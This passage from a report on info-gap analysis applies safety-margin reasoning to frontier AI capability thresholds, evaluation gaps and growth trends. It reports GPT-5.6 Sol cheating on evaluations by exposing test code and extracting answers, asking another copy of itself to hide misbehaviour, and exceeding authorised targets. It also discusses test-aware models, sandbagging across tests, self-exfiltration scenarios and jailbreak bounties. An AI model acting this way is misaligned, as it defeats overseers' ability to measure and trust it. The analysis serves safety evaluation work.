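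The better answer depends on what happens once the limit is exceeded. A council that can borrow a little but not a lot should probably prefer option 2. For a glass shelf that shatters at its limit, the size of the excess doesn't matter, so the info-gap question is the right one. The council also needed its upper limit of 20 loads. Without one, κ would equal the cost of one extra load, which is $2,000 for option 1 and $1,000 for option 2, and the budget would no longer affect the comparison.

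*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that robust satisficing gave better solutions than robust optimisation in Long, Sim and Zhou's numerical studies, although the two kinds of problem are equally hard to compute. The paper also cites studies of machine-learning problems in which robust satisficing generally did better when researchers tuned both methods by cross-validation, which means trying out settings on held-back data. An engineer facing severe uncertainty has no such data, so these results offer only limited support for using the method to set her margin.

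The more recent *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* brings the method closer to info-gap analysis. It measures the distance between a prediction and the actual outcome, instead of between two distributions, and limits the shortfall in each case, where the earlier version limited the average. The user can choose among many measures of distance, and this choice may change which option is favoured, just as the choice of widths may in info-gap analysis.

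### Would a prior do the same work?

A Bayesian analyst states her beliefs as a probability distribution (a prior), updates it as evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. She may object that info-gap analysis only hides judgements that a prior would make explicit.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2020), in *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety*, take this side in a paper on nuclear power. When the stakes are high, they write, "there is no room for *ad hoc* methods". They derive safety margins from expected utility, and split the expected social cost of a technology into two parts:

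expected cost = cost without a catastrophe + (extra cost of a catastrophe × its probability).

A safer design is worth its price if it reduces the second part by more than it adds to the first. But Wortman and his colleagues say that uncertainties about how well protective systems work are extremely difficult to quantify, and that engineers must decide even when they have little data on catastrophes. Their formula requires the probability of a catastrophe as an input, so engineers have to estimate it separately.

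The herd example gives the Bayesian some support. Troffaes and Gosling tried a prior in which the average infection probability was 0.16 per cent. The best choice under that prior was ten tests, at an expected loss of almost exactly 3 million. Info-gap analysis with a limit of 3 million also led to ten tests. They don't find the agreement surprising, because the uncertainty was of a similar size in both analyses.

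When their prior put the average infection probability at 0.02 per cent, the recommendation fell to two tests. Info-gap analysis also recommends two when the limit on expected loss is 0.5 million. Both methods depend on a number that the user has to supply, so the choice between them depends on which number the official can defend. If her department has told her the largest expected loss it will accept, she should find the info-gap number easier to defend. If she picked 3 million because it sounded reasonable, that limit is no easier to defend than a prior.

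Ben-Haim and his co-authors reply that Bayesian analysis requires knowledge of probabilities. A Bayesian would deny this, since a prior expresses a degree of belief, not a known frequency. Heal and Millner (2015), writing about climate policy, argue more persuasively for methods that can use probabilities of different quality without combining them into a single distribution. A combined distribution looks the same whether it came from a century of measurements or one expert's hunch. Γ-minimax and maximality keep the candidate distributions separate, so the analyst can see whether her choice depends on one that she has little reason to trust.

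This reply defends departures from expected utility in general, so it doesn't show that info-gap analysis is the best alternative. Some researchers have combined the approaches. The Technion's list of info-gap publications includes a 2016 paper by O'Malley and Vesselinov on "Bayesian-information-gap decision theory", with an application to carbon dioxide storage.

An info-gap analyst can also use Bayesian reasoning as a check without adopting a prior. She works out what she would have to believe for her choice to be more likely to succeed than the alternative. For example, to choose A over B on these grounds, she would have to think a value between 7 and 8 is more likely than one above 13. If she can't believe that, she should reconsider her choice, regardless of how robust each option is.

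### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What it returns | When it suits setting a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A probability distribution and a value for each outcome | The option with the best average outcome | Records are good enough to trust the tail |
| Maximin and robust optimisation | Limits on the error | The option with the best worst case | A physical or legal limit bounds the error |
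| Info-gap analysis | An estimate, a family of sets and a requirement | The error each option tolerates | The failure point is better known than the largest error |
| Γ-minimax | A set of distributions | The option with the best worst-case average | Experts disagree about the probabilities but can agree on a set |
| Maximality | A set of distributions | Every option that no rival beats under all of them | The analyst wants to discard poor margins before choosing |
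| Robust Decision Making | A simulation, ranges and goals | The conditions in which each option fails | Many factors are uncertain and the plan can still change |
| Robust satisficing (Long, Sim and Zhou) | A nominal model, a measure of distance and a target | The option whose shortfall grows most slowly | A large overshoot is much worse than a small one |

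## What safety margins for frontier AI have to cover

Anyone choosing the size of a safety margin first has to decide which errors it should cover. For developers of the most capable AI models in Europe, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) now officially lists these errors. The European Commission released the Code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

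### A margin without a number

The chapter deals with "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. For each one, a developer who signs normally defines tiers of capability. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one has to lie above anything the model has reached. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

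- the sources of the risk, for example if capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessments, for example if testers drew out less than the model can do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, which someone might circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

Signatories have no prescribed minimum margin, unit or method for combining these items, and they may express the underlying risk estimate in words such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore keep very different margins and both believe they had complied.

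The reporting rule is more demanding, because before releasing a model, a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office the details of its margins and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Identifying those conditions is close to the question info-gap analysis is used to answer. A developer could respond with generalities, or it could state how far off its test result would have to be before the model reached the next tier. The reference to past accuracy is also useful, because a record of past errors is the best basis for setting a required robustness, as it was for the surveyor of the contaminated plot.

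Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they must act if it is foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a stage of development.

### Thresholds for capability and for risk

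A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without help. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm people expect to follow, such as one successful attack in ten years. To translate a capability threshold into a risk threshold, a developer needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will stop them, and how often the remaining attempts will succeed.

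Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, the safeguards let 1 per cent of them through, and 1 per cent of those succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year, which just meets the limit. But if the true value of each of the three figures could be three times as high, the expected number could be 2.7 a year. None of these figures is easy to check before release, but a developer can test the model's capabilities, which is the main practical reason to rely on capability thresholds. The Code's tiers are also based on capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition.

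The developer still has to make the harder judgement about where to put the threshold. A capability threshold also stays fixed, even though the same capability becomes less dangerous if hospitals and power companies fix their software and more dangerous if a safeguard fails.

A margin below a capability threshold is a distance, so it needs a scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no good scale, because no available measure has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a person would need. Researchers usually count progress in doublings of this length, so an eightfold margin is three doublings.

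Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't always equally hard to achieve, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. A developer can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so doublings are a tolerable unit for current models, as long as the tasks are long enough to test them.

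### Buffers in developers' own policies

Early company policies set explicit test intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) provided for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Both companies have since replaced these versions. Developers can easily monitor increases in computing power, but to turn an interval into a safety margin they need a rule linking computing power to dangerous capability, and nobody has validated one.

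Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the triggers that replaced or supplemented such intervals. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" categories, and Google DeepMind has alerts tied to its Critical Capability Levels. A lower category can act as an early warning for the next. A margin protects people only if someone acts when it runs out, and Mengesha credits the companies with firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if they lack the required safeguards. This seems out of date for Anthropic. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

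Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to tell how much margin is left. The company crosses it when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a share prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

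Acting on a forecast before the evidence is complete is one way to keep a margin, but Anthropic may not have kept much of one. Five days before the declaration, METR published an estimate of the pace at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its measure may not exactly match the one used for the threshold, but if the two are close, Anthropic made its declaration at about the threshold rather than well below it. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

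Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, but raising a threshold enlarges the apparent margin just as lowering the nominal estimate does, so a developer should publish its margin under both the old and new thresholds.

Time can also serve as a buffer. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions). If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. The delay provides a larger buffer than that if Anthropic uses it to fix something that would otherwise fail.

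### The elicitation gap, and three scores for one model

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what a better tester would have got it to do. It is hard to measure because testers who knew how to get the better result would have done so. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of how large the problem can be.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model, Sol, more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol often cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work, and in one it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software, and the result depended heavily on how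 METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doublings above 11.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.7 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 4.5 |

Suppose a developer expects serious harm at a horizon of 90 hours and keeps an eightfold margin, so it releases no model with a horizon above about 11.3 hours. Sol would just pass under the standard scoring. If Sol's true horizon were 71 hours, about nine-tenths of the margin, measured in doublings, would be gone. If it were 270 hours, Sol would be at three times the level at which the developer expected harm. The choice of scoring rule could therefore use up the whole margin, leaving none for other errors.

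Part of this is an elicitation gap. When Sol cheated on a task, METR didn't find out whether it could have solved the task honestly. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is based on the assumption that it couldn't, so it is low if Sol was only taking a shortcut. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so different wording might have produced more honest attempts and a higher score.

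The right scoring depends on which harm is being assessed. A model that gets the answer to a research problem by breaking into protected files hasn't shown that it can do research. But the break-in should be taken seriously in an assessment of cyberattack risk, because a cyberattack would require similar abilities.

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Using other evidence this way is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depended little on the horizon measurement. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information,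 and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Growth between tests

Capabilities may rise between tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that pace, a developer that tests every three months needs a margin of three-quarters of a doubling to cover growth, and one that tests every six months needs one and a half doublings.

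These allowances are too small if progress has accelerated. If Anthropic's 1.9-fold increase in pace applied to time horizons, they would double almost three times in six months, using up nearly all of an eightfold margin. This calculation is pessimistic because benchmark points don't convert directly into hours and the four-month doubling time may already include some of the acceleration.

Companies also see AI improving at their own research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished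 models.

Public measurements can come long after a model is first used. METR warns that it may not have results for some time after a model's release and may skip some models. Developers also use models before releasing them. METR found that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were already using the most capable one in their work. If the danger comes from use inside the company, the relevant interval begins when staff get access, which may be long before public release.

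A developer could use a forecast to set a margin for growth, but forecasts can be wrong too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that an OpenAI model must complete without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, so a margin based on their forecast would have run out years early.

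### Errors in the test itself

The same researchers give a wider range of 8 minutes to 1 hour for Astra, almost three doublings, because the model solves nearly everything in their test, and a test can't distinguish between models that both get full marks. METR's intervals have widened too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, METR reported an estimate of 162 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was about 1.1 doublings above the estimate. For Sol, the upper end was 1.8 doublings above the estimate, even with cheating counted as failure.

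These intervals leave out some sources of error. METR scores each task by how long people took to complete it, and often only a few people tried. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post based largely on AI-written code, recalculates the horizons to allow for this. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The pace of growth is therefore better known than the current level, and a safety margin depends on both.

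Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that forecasts based on the chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's October figures are consistent with some gap. Its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most, well below even the lowest estimate for Sol.

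A developer can safely treat this gap as extra safety margin only if the dangerous work resembles office research, with unclear goals and results that are hard to judge. An attack on a computer system may be more like a benchmark task, because the attacker can immediately see whether it worked. A developer could reasonably use Naam's comparison for the risk of automated research but not for cyberattacks.

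METR has tried to narrow this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results in November. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should help with the strongest models, but people also take longer to complete them, which makes good human comparisons more expensive.

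### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may hide an ability, or behave well only while someone is watching. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that awareness of evaluations might be more common, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

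None of this gives a number of doublings. If a model recognises every test of a certain kind, running more of them will produce a narrower confidence interval around the wrong answer. Eradication surveys have a similar problem with device-shy animals, which no trap catches. A developer needs different evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Good results also become harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in alignment, which it may well be. But METR had found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that if later models misbehaved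 much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's score of zero is consistent with either explanation. Even without deception, no violations in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### Safeguards weaker than assumed

Developers often release a capable model on the assumption that its safeguards will block dangerous requests. They estimate the strength of those safeguards by attacking them, so the estimate depends on the attackers' skill. Anthropic used to rely partly on a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's restrictions. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal testing method at least as good as all the bounty's participants combined, because it expected to face more sophisticated attackers than the participants could imitate.

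According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) between April and September. The better method can show that earlier estimates of the classifiers' strength were too high, though it doesn't make the classifiers any weaker. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and matching the bounty hunters doesn't establish how well the classifiers would withstand attacks by a government.

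Security estimates can be wrong in the same way. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total doesn't show how serious they were, but anyone who assessed the risk of theft before the search would have missed most of them.

Adding doublings to a capability margin covers these errors poorly. In the earlier example, if the safeguards let through 10 per cent of attempts instead of 1 per cent, the expected number of attacks rises tenfold even though the model is no more capable. An analyst therefore has to treat safeguard failure as a separate uncertain quantity with its own width, because a model whose time horizon is well below the limit could still be unsafe to release.

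### Preparing for a margin that fails

Mengesha argues that current policies focus too much on prevention. He thinks they work well for controlling a single company's release decisions but leave open what governments, cloud providers and other companies should do if prevention fails. Plans that depend on an accurate forecast tend either to stall because people disagree about the forecast or to fail when it is wrong. He draws on RAND's Robust Decision Making, not info-gap analysis.

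Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Mengesha takes the idea of planning responses in advance from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity.

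He uses "robustness" to mean that institutions keep working when their assumptions fail, which is broader than the tolerable error ĥ. His proposal therefore can't determine how large a margin should be, but it affects how much protection a given margin provides. A company that could withdraw a model within a day of finding that it had overestimated its safeguards could accept a smaller margin than one that needed a month, at least for harms that develop slowly. A model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) have been published or stolen can't be withdrawn, so safety depends more on the margin.

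Mengesha also cites experimental games in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. He thinks AI companies face a similar problem. This seems plausible, though a company has far more at stake than a player in an experiment and can lobby to change the rules. If he is right, uncertainty about the failure point both increases the safety margin needed and makes each company less willing to adopt one. He expects companies to resist triggers that limit their freedom of action. One of his remedies is a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met.

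## A worked info-gap analysis of an AI safety margin

A company that promises to act at a declared trigger must decide how far below the dangerous level to set that trigger. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative.

A developer tests its models on a suite of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks. It scores each model by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. The developer expects serious harm to become likely at a time horizon of 8 hours, which is the limit. It must have safeguards working before any model reaches the limit, so it chooses a lower time horizon, the trigger, for switching them on. The safety margin, m, is the number of doublings between the trigger and the limit. With a trigger of 1 hour, m is 3, because 1 hour doubled three times is 8 hours.

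*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a suite like this to measure models on hacking tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

### From the margin to its robustness

The developer is most exposed just after a test in which a model scores slightly below the trigger, because it then carries on without safeguards until the next test, t months later. The model may already be better than its score by a doublings, which is the elicitation gap. While the developer waits, the model improves by r doublings a month. Just before the next test, its true ability is a + rt doublings above the trigger, so the safeguards come too late if

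a + rt > m.

Suppose the nominal estimates are a = 0.5 and r = 0.25, so the model's true task length is about 1.4 times its score and doubles every four months. With four months between tests, the developer expects to use up 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5 doublings of its margin.

Now let both a and r exceed their estimates by up to a fraction h. Errors in the other direction only make the model safer, so in the worst case both are at their upper ends. The safeguards are ready in time if

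(1 + h)a + (1 + h)rt ≤ m.

Solving for the largest such h gives the robustness:

ĥ = m/(a + rt) − 1,

or zero if the margin doesn't even cover the nominal estimates.

| Margin, m | Trigger | Months between tests, t | Margin used at the nominal estimates | ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 doublings | 2 h 50 min | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 doublings | 2 h | 4 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 doublings | 1 h | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
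| 2 doublings | 2 h | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |

A robustness of 1 means that the safeguards would still be ready even if the elicitation gap were a full doubling and the model's capability doubled every two months. From the second row, the developer can reach this robustness by adding a doubling to the margin, which means switching on the safeguards about four months earlier, or by testing six times a year instead of three.

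The developer can also start from a required robustness F and solve for the margin, m = (1 + F)(a + rt), as Ben-Haim did for the cantilever. To tolerate errors of 50 per cent with tests every four months, it needs a margin of 2.25 doublings, which puts the trigger at about 1 hour 40 minutes. Frequent testing can replace only part of this margin, because it doesn't reduce the elicitation gap. Even with continuous testing, robustness could not exceed m/a − 1.

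### Two policies that change places

Suppose the developer is choosing between policy A, with a margin of 3 doublings and a test every 4 months, and policy B, with a margin of 2 doublings and a test every 1.5 months.

| Estimated elicitation gap, a | ĥ, policy A | ĥ, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 0.875 doublings | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 doubling | 0.50 | 0.45 |

B is more robust if the estimated gap is half a doubling, and A is more robust if it is a full doubling. The developer can rely on this ranking only if it knows the gap to within about 0.4 of a doubling, which it almost certainly doesn't. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January, GPT-4o's score on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, or 0.6 doublings. The difference was smaller on METR's enlarged set of tasks (6 minutes against 5), but changing the testing software can evidently shift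 a score by as much as the nominal gap.

A test may also understate ability by design. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, so that it can compare models over time. In longer simulated attacks it used up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would have kept improving with more. A developer with a similar cap should expect a gap well above half a doubling. The developer could estimate part of the gap by lifting the cap, but when AISI did this, success rates became too high for it to calculate a task length.

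The time needed to respond can also reverse the ranking. The formula assumes the safeguards are ready the moment a test is due, but the developer has to run the test, study the results and switch the safeguards on. METR says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. A delay adds the same number of months to both policies but lowers B's robustness more, because B has the smaller margin. With a = 0.5, the policies tie at a delay of 1.5 months. METR's recent investigation of AI research at Anthropic, a much deeper exercise than a routine test, took 11 weeks. If the developer needed that long to reach a conclusion, A would have a robustness of 0.41 and B 0.33.

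### Rival growth trends

The estimate of r depends on which trend the developer believes. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a trend for hacking tasks measured by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models and ten security professionals. The table shows what each trend implies for the two policies, with a = 0.5 and no delay.

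| Trend | Doubling time | ĥ, policy A | ĥ, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.30 | 2.06 |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.10 | 1.36 |
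| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The robustness of policy A ranges from about 1.7 to 0.6 across METR's three trends, which differ mainly in how far back they go. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, gives a robustness of 0.8 to 1.4. So the choice of starting year matters more here than the statistical error within a trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changes when the analysis allows for errors in the human task times, but that check doesn't show which years to include.

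A developer that relied on AISI's figures, with a margin of 2 doublings and a test every four months, would have calculated a robustness of 1.0 in November 2025 and 0.48 three months later, with no change in its policy. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

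The four-month doubling time in the example is close to the newer estimates. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, or 4 months if it includes Mythos Preview. But growth may now be faster. If r were 1.9 times 0.25, in line with the acceleration at Anthropic that The Indian Express reported, A would have a robustness of 0.25 and B 0.65. At 2.8 times, the top of METR's confidence interval, A would fail even if every other estimate were right, while B would still have a robustness of 0.29. These figures are rough, partly because one company's pace may not be typical.

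The estimate also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that Anthropic's estimate from a few weeks earlier was about 1.7. It rose to 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A reviewer who saw only public models would therefore have underestimated r.

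He also recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If 1.9 is right, the true rate was 46 to 65 per cent higher than Greenblatt expected. AISI's estimate of the growth rate rose by 70 per cent between November and February. METR's estimate of the rate since 2023 rose by 26 per cent when it changed its tasks and re-estimated its models. In all three cases the earlier figure was an underestimate. Three cases that somebody happened to write about aren't a proper record of errors, but they suggest that a robustness of 0.33 is too low.

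Naam, by contrast, finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is weak evidence for a lower r on a suite of hacking tasks, because a computer can usually check whether a hack worked. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in fields where results can be checked this way. The developer should therefore base r on tasks similar to the ones it is worried about.

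### What survives a change of estimate

The failure condition, a + rt > m, does not depend on the nominal estimates or the widths. Policy A fails if a + 4r exceeds 3, and policy B fails if a + 1.5r exceeds 2. The developer can publish both conditions, and anyone can test them against their own view of a and r.

| True doubling time | Largest elicitation gap A tolerates | Largest elicitation gap B tolerates |
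|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.5 doublings | 1.8 doublings |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 months | 0.33 | 1.0 |

A has one more doubling of margin than B, but B's tests are 2.5 months closer together. B is therefore safer only if models grow by more than one doubling in 2.5 months. If they grow more slowly, A succeeds whenever B does, and also in some cases where B fails.

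The elicitation gap doesn't affect this comparison, since it uses up the same amount of either margin. Yet the robustness ranking changed when the estimated gap rose from 0.5 to 1, because ĥ measures errors along a single path from the nominal estimate, on which the gap and the growth rate rise by the same fraction. Starting from a = 0.5, growth along that path becomes faster than a doubling every 2.5 months before either policy fails, and B does better at those rates. Starting from a = 1, the larger gap uses up both margins while growth is still slower than that, and A does better.

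This supports Sniedovich's complaint that the robustness ranking can depend on a poorly known estimate. Here it even depends on an estimate that has no bearing on which policy is safer. The ranking also depends on the widths. If the developer thinks the elicitation gap might be wrong by one doubling and the growth rate by only 0.1 doublings a month, the robustness is (m − a − rt)/(1 + 0.1t). With the same nominal estimates, A then scores 1.07 and B scores 0.98.

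The developer would do better to ask forecasters whether its models might double their task length in less than 2.5 months, or about 76 days. All the trends in the earlier table are slower than this, so they favour A. A growth rate 1.9 times the nominal one, or a doubling about every two months, favours B. The developer could also avoid the choice by combining A's margin with B's schedule, if it has the resources for both. This would give a robustness of 2.4 at the original estimates.

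### A sudden jump

All these calculations assume steady growth. If a model suddenly gains j doublings just after a test, perhaps because of a new training method, the safeguards are late when a + rt + j exceeds m. At the nominal estimates, A can absorb a jump of 1.5 doublings, nearly a threefold increase in task length, and B can absorb 1.125. Even daily testing would raise B's limit only to 1.5 doublings, the same as A's with a test every four months.

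*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that stays harmless until some quantity, such as the computing power used in training, passes a critical value, after which the harm jumps. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance of passing the critical value. Perrier recommends finding such quantities and keeping them well away from their critical values. The paper assumes the jump and offers no data on whether AI systems behave like this. Its worked example has no jump, because the system's state grows smoothly from zero once the quantity passes the critical value.

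A jump is also hard to recognise in real data. METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its tracker in September 2025 with a task length of 122 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 in December with 289 minutes. That is a rise of about 1.2 doublings in under three months, compared with about 0.7 expected from a four-month doubling time. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the extra half-doubling or so could easily be noise.

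A jump can also happen without a new model. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview that AISI received completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tests only when it announces a new model would miss such changes, so it should count t from one tested checkpoint to the next, for every version that its staff or customers can use.

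### A model that hides what it can do

The formula includes only one test interval, on the assumption that the next test will catch a model that has passed the trigger. A model that deliberately underperforms may score just below the trigger in test after test while its real ability grows. At the nominal estimates, it would reach the limit after (m − a)/r months, which is 10 months under policy A and 6 under policy B. Before then, it would go undetected in two more tests under A and three under B. B's frequent testing therefore provides no protection against such a model.

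An analyst could represent this by greatly increasing *a*, but she would have no basis for choosing its value. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by more than 4.5 doublings depending on how METR counted cheating, and no margin in this example would cover an error that large. Deliberate failure is presumably harder to spot than cheating in plain sight.

The developer needs evidence from outside the test suite, which for METR means deep access to a company's internal systems. In its report on Sol, METR praised OpenAI for avoiding training against the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. It also praised OpenAI for monitoring how its own staff used the model and for telling METR about the incidents this uncovered. These practices make it less likely that the calculation rests on a false score, though they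 don't change ĥ.

### Safeguards that fail together

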